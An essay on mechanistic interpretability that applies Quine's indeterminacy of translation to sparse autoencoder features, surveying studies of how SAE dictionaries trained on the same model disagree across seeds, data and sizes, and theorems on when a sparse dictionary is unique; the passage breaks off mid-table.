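Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that represents something, from its content, what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to the word "feature", which researchers use for both. (The lead author is not the Williams who wrote *Gavagai again*.) A blog post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, gives examples of both uses from a single 2020 paper on image models. That paper uses "features" for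 parts of the network when it describes early layers as containing features "like edge or curve detectors", and for parts of dogs when it describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads".

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that interpretability researchers call features: neurons, directions in activation space, SAE dictionary entries, and circuit components. All four are internal parts of the model that a researcher can intervene on, so they are all candidates for vehicles. Researchers who use the word in these different ways disagree about vehicles, and resolving that disagreement would not determine what any vehicle represents.

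In these terms, the directions an SAE finds are candidate vehicles, and their labels are candidate contents. The directions are only candidates because a representation, as Williams and colleagues use the term, has the function of encoding information and so helping to produce suitable behaviour. An SAE could find a direction that tracks some property of the input but that the rest of the network does not use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that models do encode linguistic properties their task does not require, and that how accurately a researcher can read a property off the activations does not necessarily track how much it matters to the model's behaviour.

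A researcher can therefore ask two questions about a direction in an image model, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether the direction is one vehicle or a mixture of several. The second is whether, if it is one vehicle, it represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things.

### Units, labels and referents

Suppose researchers train an SAE on an image model and find a feature that is active on all their pictures of wolves. Three things might still be unsettled.

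They might not know whether the feature is a real unit. A second SAE, trained on the same activation vectors, might have separate features for wolves' heads and grey fur instead of a wolf feature. This gap concerns units, or vehicles. Hu and colleagues are referring to it when they call SAE features "underdetermined" as mechanisms, because the features are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity. The design of SAEs makes such disagreement between them more likely. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points out that the researcher fixes the number of features in advance and that nothing limits how similar two features may be, so a dictionary can contain features that are each interpretable but hard to tell apart.

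The researchers might agree on the unit and still have the wrong label. If every wolf in their pictures was standing in snow, "wolf" and "snow" would fit the feature's firing pattern equally well. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) uses a well-known image classifier that confused the two to argue that machine-learning systems face Quine's inscrutability of reference. Demichelis compares the classifier to the linguist, trying to work out from examples what "wolf" designates. But a photograph of a wolf on grass would separate the two labels, just as further cases let Quine's linguist rule out "White" and "Animal". Demichelis partly concedes this by saying that the system may keep calling the snow "wolf" as long as nothing indicates otherwise.

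The same case can involve gaps about both labels and units. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a hypothetical SAE trained on data in which gender and profession are strongly correlated. The SAE might learn one feature that links the two, and an engineer might intervene on that feature to reduce the model's bias. The intervention could fail on text that doesn't follow this correlation, either because the feature has a different function there or because a different set of features would be appropriate. New data could reveal either problem.

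Suppose the researchers have tested wolves on grass and snow without wolves, and that every SAE they train has the same wolf feature. Any picture of a wolf is still a picture of undetached wolf parts and of a brief stage in a wolf's life. No further picture could settle which of the three the feature refers to, because no picture could show one without the others. This gap about referents is the only one of Quine's kind. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) also reads Quine as caring less about how many meanings a word might have than about the fact that some of them always apply to the same stimuli as the true one. The paper shows that a learner who ranks candidate meanings by plausibility can learn words even if there are infinitely many candidates.

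Closing the gap about units would not settle what a feature stands for. Non-identifiability arises when one sequence of observations is compatible with several estimates of what lies behind it. Better data or stronger assumptions can make the estimate unique, and some theorems give conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique. Such a theorem could close the gap about units completely, but the wolf feature in a provably unique dictionary could still stand for wolves or for undetached wolf parts. Some writers nonetheless treat the two gaps as the same. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), for instance, identifies the indeterminacy of translation with non-identifiability.

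For Quine's argument to carry over to features, then, two things must be true:

- Some features have rival labels that no possible input could separate.
- No other fact about the network, its training or its use makes one of those labels correct.

The first condition is easy to satisfy for any feature that seems to stand for a physical object, since whole objects come with their parts and stages. The second condition corresponds to Quine's fifth premise, and the argument about features depends on it as much as the argument about the native's speech did.

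### Reference relative to a dictionary

The existence of rival dictionaries suggests another argument, which sounds like Quine's claim that reference is relative to a background language. It can be stated in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several dictionaries describe a model's activations equally well.
2. These dictionaries assign different referents to the same internal state.
3. Nothing further selects one of the dictionaries as the correct one.
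4. Therefore an internal state has a referent only relative to a dictionary.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, which researchers can test by training many SAEs on one model and comparing their reconstruction error, their sparsity and how well the model predicts text when it runs on their reconstructions. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features, and *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found the same for SAEs of different widths. These differences alone do not establish premise 1, because one dictionary may be worse than another. A proof that only one dictionary can achieve the best result would count against the premise if real activations meet the conditions of the proof. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features", which more or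 less accepts premise 1 but does not imply that the valid decompositions contradict one another.

Premise 2 requires different dictionaries to conflict, which is harder to establish than it looks. In a dictionary with the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation vector (3, 4) is 5 units of one feature. In a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 3 units of one feature and 4 of another. If the first dictionary's label is "wolf" and the second's are "grey" and "animal", all three can be correct, since a wolf is a grey animal. The labels also belong to three different directions, so no direction has two referents. Quine's manuals, by contrast, conflict because they translate the same word, "gavagai", in incompatible ways.

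A researcher with the first dictionary might say that the model has a unit for wolves, and a researcher with the second might deny it. That is a real conflict, but it is about which vehicles the model has. The researchers would disagree about referents only if both dictionaries contained the same feature, or nearly the same one, with labels that could not both be right. If some input would separate those labels, new data can show that at least one is wrong. If no input would, the labels are like "wolf" and "undetached wolf part", and a researcher with a single dictionary already faces that choice. In either case, the second dictionary does not seem to add anything to the problem of reference, much as Kirk found that two rival physical theories added nothing to Quine's argument from above.

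Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, which gives some support to premise 3. They compare networks to living things, which biologists study as organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one. But this comparison weakens the support for premise 2, because descriptions of a heart and of its cells do not compete. Williams and colleagues also think that a researcher's purpose, such as controlling outputs, understanding how a model generalises or detecting deception, gives good grounds for choosing a decomposition. If so, the choice depends on the purpose, and one dictionary could still be better than another for that purpose.

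Hu and colleagues are more hopeful that evidence can settle the matter. They treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test against what happens at neighbouring levels, and they look for what stays the same across analyses. They cite a 2026 result in which individual features varied between independently trained SAEs but subspaces were reproducible. A subspace is the set of points reachable by combining a group of directions, such as a plane inside a larger space. If the model's real vehicles are subspaces, rival dictionaries may be like different pairs of axes drawn on one plane. Nothing would single out one pair as correct, but the dictionaries would still span the same plane.

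Two further kinds of evidence bear on premise 3. Interventions might show that the network's later layers depend on the units in one dictionary but not those in another. A theory of content, an account of how vehicles come to represent what they do, might also favour some assignments of referents over others. Some theories that philosophers have proposed start from the information a vehicle carries about the world, and others from a structural match between internal activity and the domain it represents.

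### Counting the matchings between two dictionaries

A small Python package released in 2026, *gavagai*, is supposed to measure "translation indeterminacy" between two SAE dictionaries. It produces a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means that there is a single way to align the two dictionaries and 1 means "radical indeterminacy". The package computes the score as follows:

1. The user chooses a similarity relation and a tolerance ε. The relation can compare the features' directions, the tokens on which they are active, or the effects of removing them on the model's output.
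2. The package links each feature in one dictionary to every feature in the other that is similar enough. For directions, with ε = 0.1, that means a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.
3. It counts the one-to-one matchings that use only linked pairs, and stops at 1,000. Call this count n.
4. It converts the count to a score:

score = 1 − 1 / (1 + log n)

With natural logarithms, one matching gives a score of 0, two give 0.41, ten give 0.70 and 1,000 give 0.87, so the cap on n keeps the score below 1. A few ambiguous links are enough to reach the cap. Suppose that in ten places two features of one dictionary are both linked to the same two features of the other, and that every other feature has exactly one partner. Each of the ten places allows two pairings, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matchings, and the dictionaries get the highest possible score even if thousands of their other features are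 well matched. The package also includes a check that blocks the release of a modified model if the score is too high. At the threshold of 0.3 in its documentation, the check passes only when there is exactly one matching.

When no features are linked, the package sets n to 1,000. The first example in its documentation compares two dictionaries of 1,024 random directions in a 768-dimensional space. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so hardly any pair would have a cosine similarity above 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, there would be no links and the score would be 0.87. Two dictionaries with more than a thousand acceptable matchings get the same score.

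For Quine, translation is indeterminate when too many manuals fit. The opposite case is when none fits, and then the linguist has failed to translate. Likewise, two dictionaries with no features in common divide things into different units. Whoever compares the dictionaries can also produce either result by changing the tolerance for a match. A tight enough tolerance links only identical features, while a loose enough one allows a huge number of matchings. The research group EleutherAI avoids this problem by taking the single best matching and examining how similar the paired features are. The similarities fall into two clusters, which a count of matchings would not show.

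Even a high score that comes from many matchings is weak evidence of indeterminacy in Quine's sense. Every pair in every matching must fall within the tolerance, so rival matchings only swap features that already resemble each other on the chosen measure. Manuals A and B, by contrast, assign different referents to "gavagai". The documentation presents the score's dependence on the chosen similarity relation as a case of Quine's ontological relativity, but all three relations compare features only with other features, not with what they represent. The package's documented limitations include "No semantic grounding" and the possibility that two features with a cosine similarity of 0.95 may represent entirely different concepts if their SAEs were trained on different data.

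The clearest test is to compare a dictionary with itself. If its features are well separated, each one matches only itself, so there is only one matching and the score is 0. But the dictionary's wolf feature could still stand for wolves, undetached wolf parts or stages in a wolf's life.

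## How far dictionaries trained on one model disagree

The argument that features refer only relative to a dictionary works only if there are dictionaries of one model that are about equally good but conflict over what their features refer to. Since January 2025, researchers have trained many SAEs on the same model while changing only the random seed, the amount of training data or the number of features. The resulting dictionaries differ greatly, but these differences need not be conflicts over referents. One dictionary may lack a feature that another has, divide the same material more finely, or use different directions within the same region of activation space.

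### Changing only the random seed

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on a middle layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs had 32,768 features, used the TopK design and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting values differed. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features by this rule. SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

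Training more SAEs found counterparts for only some of the unmatched features. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. As more seeds were added, this share fell so slowly that a curve levelling off above zero fitted it better than one falling to zero.

The overlap also depends on how researchers train the SAE, so a figure such as 30% reflects both the model and the training method. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap shrank when they added features or let more of them be active at once, and grew with longer training. SAEs with the older L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Leask and colleagues used the L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries on GPT-2. They found that 94% of features had a close counterpart in another dictionary of the same size, although they compared only the decoder directions.

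Paulo and Belrose had a language model label every feature in two of the dictionaries and scored the labels by detection. The average score was 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. Features that recurred in more dictionaries had better labels on average, but many features that appeared in only one dictionary also had labels that scored well. One of these was "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a label about short runs of characters inside longer words, which scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, and most poorly matched features had low or middling scores. Still, the pair shows that a single training run can miss features that people would find intelligible.

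The directions for these two labels had a similarity of 0.10, so they were nearly perpendicular. They were paired only because one-to-one matching pairs every feature, even those with no good match. One dictionary has a feature for Supreme Court citations and the other seems to have none, so the two labels are not rival translations of the same thing.

### Changing the amount of training data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. It used three language models and four SAE designs, and kept layer, width and other settings fixed within each comparison.

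Reconstruction converged much faster than the features did. The researchers scored how well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstructions, where 1 means it predicts as well as it normally does and 0 means it predicts as badly as it does with the layer zeroed out. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average gap to the reference's score was 0.007 after training on 5 million tokens and 0.002 after 50 million. By Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens shared 2.2% of its features with the reference, and the one trained on 50 million shared 28.9%. ReLU SAEs shared more of their features, 28% and 47% respectively.

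This is good evidence that different dictionaries can describe a model almost equally well. The 50-million-token dictionary and the reference score almost the same on the usual measure of quality, yet fewer than a third of their features match closely. The experiment may even understate the disagreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same position number in both dictionaries (1,507 in one case, 2,782 in the other). This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random values, so they probably started from the same ones, which makes SAEs easier to match.

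The dictionaries were still clearly related. With 5 million tokens, matching features by encoder vector and by decoder direction already gave the same partner for 67% of them. Most features had a recognisable counterpart, but its direction was not yet close enough to count as a match.

### What a similarity of 0.7 means

Ghosh and colleagues also varied the threshold itself. These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B, again compared with a reference trained on 500 million tokens:

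| Training tokens | Same partner by both matchings | Also similarity ≥ 0.3 | Also ≥ 0.5 | Also ≥ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66% | 34% | 7% | 1% |
| 25 million | 81% | 66% | 36% | 9% |
| 50 million | 85% | 73% | 49% | 18% |

Both 73% and 18% are accurate figures for the share of features that the last pair of dictionaries has in common. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is far from chance in spaces this large but also far from identity. Paulo and Belrose found two clusters of similarities, which gave them some reason to set a cutoff. But the pairs on which their two matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, so a cutoff of 0.7 is close to that group's average and excludes some of its pairs.

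Lowering the threshold also has a drawback, because it can match features that are hard to see as the same. One pair in Ghosh and colleagues' examples had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and both matchings agreed on it. But the label in the small-data dictionary was about medical topics, particularly cancer, while the label in the reference was about mathematical expressions, code and lists.

There are also signs that 0.7 is too lenient. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from an image model, separately removed its match from an SAE with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. Li counted a pair as equivalent if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. A little arithmetic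 shows why a similarity of 0.7 is not enough. If two features are always active together and equally strongly, and their directions have a similarity of c, then the squared difference between what they add to the activation vector, relative to the squared size of either contribution, is

2 − 2c

At c = 0.7 this is 0.6, more than twice Li's limit, and it doesn't fall to 0.25 until c reaches 0.875. In Li's preliminary tests, the rule that best predicted which pairs would pass required a similarity of at least 0.96 between the decoder directions.

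Features can be compared by firing pattern as well as by direction. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two features can have exactly the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together in the same proportion, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation vector perfectly. In practice, features with similar directions usually have similar firing patterns. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, the two measures were closely correlated wherever the similarity of direction was above 0.5.

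No threshold gives the true amount of disagreement, but changing the threshold affects comparisons between training methods less than it affects the percentages. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on a 70-million-parameter model with three seeds at each setting. The share of features that recurred in all three runs was 64% with 64 features active at once, but only 3.4% with 256 active. Most features in the 256-active SAEs hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the others recurred. When they replaced the 0.7 threshold with one set separately for each sparsity level from the similarities of random pairs, the match rate with 256 active rose from 1–4.4% to 12.6–15%, still far below the rates for the sparser SAEs.

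### Features that one dictionary lacks

An unmatched feature may capture something the other dictionary misses, or it may describe the same thing differently, and a low match rate does not show which. Leask and colleagues (2025) devised a test called stitching to tell the two cases apart. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, on one layer of GPT-2. They then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error.

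If adding a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one lowers the error, the smaller dictionary was missing something, and the added feature is "novel". If the error rises, the dictionary now represents the same information twice, and the researchers can replace the old features that resemble the new one with the new one. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used each new feature's highest similarity to any feature in the smaller dictionary as a shortcut. For GPT-2, adding features with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and adding features above 0.7 tended to increase it. For two public SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the dividing line was 0.4, which is another reason not to treat 0.7 as a natural boundary.

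Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the 768-feature dictionary. One of them was active on "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, about half the difference between the two dictionaries.

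So the dictionaries disagree partly because the smaller one leaves things out. It reconstructs the "make sure" state badly, rather than assigning it a different referent, and in this respect it is a worse description of the model. Such a pair fails the first requirement of the argument about relative reference, which is that the two dictionaries be equally good.

### Coarser and finer cuts

The replaceable features are more interesting because both dictionaries cover the same material. Some result from feature splitting, like the base64 features of Bricken and colleagues. Leask and colleagues connected features whose similarity was above the threshold and found families they could swap for one another, with one broad feature in one dictionary and two or more specific ones in the other.

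Splitting makes match rates hard to interpret. Suppose a feature splits into two with the same direction as the original, each active on half of the original's occasions (weighted by squared strength). By the formula of Suvorikova and colleagues, the similarity between the original's firing pattern and that of each half is √(1/2), or about 0.71. If the feature splits into three equal parts, the similarity is √(1/3), or about 0.58. A threshold of 0.7 on firing patterns would then count the feature as matched after the two-way split and lost after the three-way split, although neither split loses anything. One-to-one matching on directions can pair the original with only one of its parts, so it has to match the other parts to different features.

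The labels of a split feature and its parts can all be right, as "wolf", "grey" and "animal" could. Absorption, however, can make a label wrong. For example, a dictionary may have a general feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes this as splitting in which one part is a leftover category, roughly "starts with S but is none of the words with their own feature". The sparsity objective favors this because it penalizes one active feature less than two. If a second dictionary has a general feature that does activate on "short", both general features may well be labeled "starts with S". That label is wrong for the first dictionary, but anyone can discover the error by checking the word "short". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a dictionary may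 differ from the list of features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly, so an odd gap in a feature is not always an SAE error.

Larger dictionaries also merge features. Some of the replaceable features that Leask and colleagues found resembled several features in the smaller dictionary at once. This suggested that the larger SAE had combined them, much as it might use one feature for blue squares instead of one for blue and one for squares. To separate these combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activation vectors. The meta-SAE rebuilt each feature direction as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304.

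In their best-known example, the meta-SAE breaks down the direction of a feature for Albert Einstein into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person", space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. To test whether such breakdowns are informative, the researchers gave a language model the labels of the parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE, similar in size to the meta-SAE, trained on GPT-2's activations. So the larger dictionary's single Einstein feature corresponds roughly to several features of a smaller dictionary.

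Leask and colleagues conclude that the features of large SAEs are often not atomic. That is true of the dictionary, but it may not be true of the model. Any direction can be written as a sum of other directions, so the finding matters only because the sums are short and the parts make sense. Across all features, the meta-SAE also accounts for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the parts look more like associations than components. For example, the feature for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The model might still treat Einstein as a single unit.

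One dictionary describes a state as Einstein, and the other describes the same state as a famous scientist connected with Germany. These descriptions stand for different things, since Max Planck was also a famous German scientist. But the dictionaries do not assign the state rival referents, because both descriptions are true of a passage about Einstein and, as with "wolf" and "grey", the labels belong to different directions. The dictionaries do not settle whether the model has a single vehicle for Einstein or represents him through a handful that it also uses for other things.

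### Different axes for one region

Omission and splitting explain much of the difference between dictionaries of different sizes. They explain less when only the seed changes, because both SAEs then have the same number of features and are equally likely to split them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied this case on a much larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. The feature's reappearance rate is that count divided by 95.

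The average recurrence rate was about 0.75, but few features were near the average. About half recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and the researchers call these stable. Around 10%, the unstable features, recurred in at most 5% of the other runs. More training reduced the unstable group, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features affected the model much less than stable ones did. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing unstable features still reduced reconstruction quality only slightly and had a modest effect on the model's predictions, while removing stable ones did far more damage. Unstable features tended to have labels about spelling, such as 'the substring "Tro" at the start of words', while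 labels for stable ones were more often about phrases and how words function. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones.

A control experiment suggests that recurrence reflects something in the trained model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group of features collapsed, although labels for the features from this model could still score well. They also built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief tuning, it reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE. If a dictionary can use the recurring features without losing accuracy, that is a reason to prefer it, which counts against the claim that there is no basis for choosing among dictionaries.

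Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from runs with different seeds seem to cover the same part of the activation space with different directions. They took the unstable directions from one run, found the subspace that fitted them best, and measured how much of another run's unstable directions lay inside it. The subspace fitted those directions almost as well as the other run's own best subspace did.

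However, the region is large. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, and by the paper's measure the unstable features effectively occupy between 59% and 65% of them, or roughly 450 to 500. Stable features occupy about 80%. A subspace that size contains much of almost any direction, so a close fit between runs is weaker evidence of a distinctive region than it would be for a plane. A classifier provides better evidence. The researchers trained it to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run, and it worked nearly as well on other runs. They caution that different choices of axes may not account for every unstable feature.

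They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in all directions and 20 confined to a single plane, and generated activation vectors by adding eight features at a time. SAEs trained on these vectors recovered the 80 in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, and the directions the SAEs found there were often mixtures of the real ones.

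The researchers had put 20 features in the plane, so there was a fact about which features it contained, but the dictionaries still disagreed about them. The researchers also recovered some of these features by taking examples with exactly one unstable feature active, adding back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and looking for clusters in the result. So dictionaries can disagree persistently when one answer is correct, which is underdetermination. In a real model nobody has put the features there, and a region may have no preferred axes at all. Disagreement between seeds cannot show whether a region has one correct set of features or no preferred axes.

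Some regions of a model's activation space probably have no preferred axes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examined concepts that vary continuously or form a cycle, such as years and days of the week, which a model may represent along a curve. SAEs covered such curves with several overlapping features, each active on one stretch, and only the group as a whole reflected the shape of the concept. Suppose one SAE has a feature for roughly 1975 to 1990 and another has one for roughly 1982 to 1998. The two features are compatible, and a passage about 1985 activates both. It would be odd to ask which stretch the model "really" represents. Both dictionaries place the passage around 1985, but they divide the years differently, just as history can be divided by decade or by reign.

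### When the dictionaries agree

If two dictionaries ever give the same feature incompatible labels, that feature should be among those that recur. Lim and colleagues checked whether features that met the 0.7 threshold were the same across runs or only had a neighbour in the right region. They correlated each stable feature's activity with that of its match in another run. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next most similar direction. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence against the shared-subspace account. It does show that stable features are not arbitrary axes, but Gerasimov and colleagues had proposed that account to explain the unstable features.

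Labels on well-matched features also tend to agree. In Paulo and Belrose's examples, a pair with a similarity of 0.97 had labels about adverbs of frequency in both dictionaries, and a pair at 0.75 had labels about percent signs. Ghosh and colleagues' closest pair had nearly identical labels about comparative adjectives. These are a few chosen examples, but none shows incompatible interpretations of the same feature across two dictionaries.

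This agreement is weak evidence that the labels have the right referent. Paulo and Belrose use "feature" only for the concept that a dictionary item may represent, and they explicitly assume that two items matched by their method refer to the same concept. The assumption is reasonable, but their method doesn't test it, because it compares directions. The matching labels don't test it either. The same language model wrote both from much the same passages, so if one label is wrong, the other is probably wrong in the same way.

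## When a sparse dictionary is unique

Two SAEs that disagree may both be imperfect approximations of the same dictionary. Premise 1 of the argument for relative reference, that several dictionaries describe a model's activations equally well, would be false if only one could describe them exactly. Mathematicians have proved uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries, and researchers are now trying to apply them to SAEs.

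### Why reconstruction alone fixes nothing

Write a dictionary's directions as the columns of a matrix A, and the strengths for one input as a list z. Leaving out the offset, the reconstruction is Az. Now take any invertible matrix R, meaning one whose effect another matrix, R⁻¹, undoes. Then

Az = (AR)(R⁻¹z)

so the dictionary AR, with the strengths R⁻¹z, gives exactly the same reconstruction. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 3 and 4 rebuild the vector (3, 4). Rotating both directions gives (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and strengths of 5 and 0 on these rebuild (3, 4) just as well. As Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, point out, training a linear autoencoder only to reconstruct finds the right subspace but leaves the directions inside it open.

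Sparsity can remove this freedom. Suppose the activation vectors are (3, 0), (0, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 1). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each vector needs one feature. With the rotated pair, (3, 0) needs two features, with strengths of 1.8 and −2.4, and an ordinary SAE doesn't allow negative strengths. If each input can have only one active feature, only the original directions work, though their order and scale can change.

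Whether sparsity favors one pair of directions depends on the data. If the vectors were scattered all over the plane, nearly every vector would take two features to represent, whichever pair was used, so sparsity would give no reason to prefer one pair over another.

### The spark condition

An SAE usually has more features than the activation space has dimensions, so one vector may have several sparse descriptions even when the dictionary is fixed. In the toy dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) is either 3 units of the first plus 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third.

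Call a list of strengths k-sparse if at most k of them are non-zero. A dictionary A satisfies the spark condition at level k if no two different k-sparse lists give the same vector:

if Af = Af′, and f and f′ are both k-sparse, then f = f′

The condition is named after the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of its smallest set of linearly dependent directions. The condition holds when the spark is greater than 2k, because the difference between two k-sparse lists has at most 2k non-zero entries. In the toy dictionary, any two directions are independent but the three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. Descriptions with one active feature are therefore unique, but descriptions with two may not be.

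No efficient method is known for computing the spark of a large dictionary, but a dictionary of random directions satisfies the condition with high probability if k is small enough.

A theorem that Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer published in 2015 extends uniqueness from the strengths to the dictionary itself. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt it to SAEs. Fix the number of features m and the sparsity k. There is a set of

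N = k · C(m, k)²

k-sparse lists, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m, with the following property. Let a dictionary A turn these lists into activation vectors. If another dictionary A′ of the same size rebuilds all the vectors with k-sparse lists of its own, and both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition, then A′ is just A with its features reordered and rescaled.

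For a TopK SAE, Song and colleagues replace the spark condition with one that is easier to check. Decoding any k-sparse list and then encoding the result must return the original list. Two different lists then can't decode to the same vector, because the encoder would have to return both. The SAE must also have exactly k active features, which TopK guarantees, and almost no reconstruction error on data that includes the N special cases.

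Nobody can check the last requirement on a real model, because the model's own lists are unknown. N is also enormous, about 10²⁰⁰ for 16,384 features with 32 active at a time. But the theorem only gives a sufficient number, and far fewer examples may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues generated 8-dimensional vectors from 16 known features, three at a time. N is 940,800 here, but with only 50,000 vectors, TopK SAEs matched the true dictionary with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ordinary ReLU SAEs.

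Matching the number of SAE features to the number in the data was important. When an SAE had 160 features and the data only 80, its best-matching features had a similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but SAEs from different seeds had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. These dictionaries disagreed even though each contained close matches to the true features, because several learned features could represent one true feature and different runs learned different extras. When the SAE had 80 features and the data 800, the similarity was 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between seeds.

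Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, using the training settings that gave the highest agreement across seeds. The average similarity between matched features was about 0.80. This is compatible with the 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, since an average of 0.80 can include many pairs that fail a strict test. Average similarity rose with feature frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and for these a language model rated the agreement between the two labels at 8.3 out of 10 on average. Song and colleagues treat these results as evidence of approximate consistency and do not claim that the theorem applies to language models.

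### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares dictionaries with the same number of features and the same sparsity. But researchers choose both, and many disagreements between SAEs come from different choices. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a stronger result that covers some of these cases, with computer-checked proofs.

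They start from a postulate about the model: there is a dictionary of M directions, A, such that every activation vector is exactly Az(x), where z(x) has at most K non-zero strengths, none of them negative. They call its features atomic. Any dictionary in their theory must also have directions of length 1 and satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries and some fixed γ between 0 and 1. (For a rival dictionary, its own sparsity takes the place of K.) This is a stronger version of the spark condition. Different sparse lists must give vectors that are clearly apart as well as different.

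The theorem also requires the features' strengths to vary enough across inputs. For any K features, each input on which exactly those K are active gives a point in K-dimensional space, with the K strengths as its coordinates. These points must not all fit into finitely many subspaces of lower dimension. With K = 2, for example, they must not all lie on finitely many lines through the origin.

Under these conditions, no other dictionary that describes every activation exactly can use fewer than K features at a time. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M features must sometimes use at least 2K. A larger dictionary that uses K or more features at a time is still possible. For example, one can add a direction and never use it.

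A model that represents pictures of coloured shapes can illustrate the richness condition. Each picture has one of three colours and one of three shapes. The model might use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for each picture. Or it might use nine features, one for each combination, such as "red square", with only one active for each picture.

Let the six directions be perpendicular and of length 1. The combined direction for a red square is then (red + square)/√2. Suppose that the intensity of the colour always equals the intensity of the shape, so that a faint picture has 1 unit of each and a vivid one has 4. Both dictionaries are then exact, because 2 red + 2 square is also 2.83 units of "red square". Now let the two intensities vary independently:

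| Activation vector | Six features, two at a time | Nine combined features, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 red + 2 square | exact | 2.83 units of "red square": exact |
| 3 red + 1 square | exact | at best 2.83 units of "red square", which gives 2 red + 2 square: squared error 2 |

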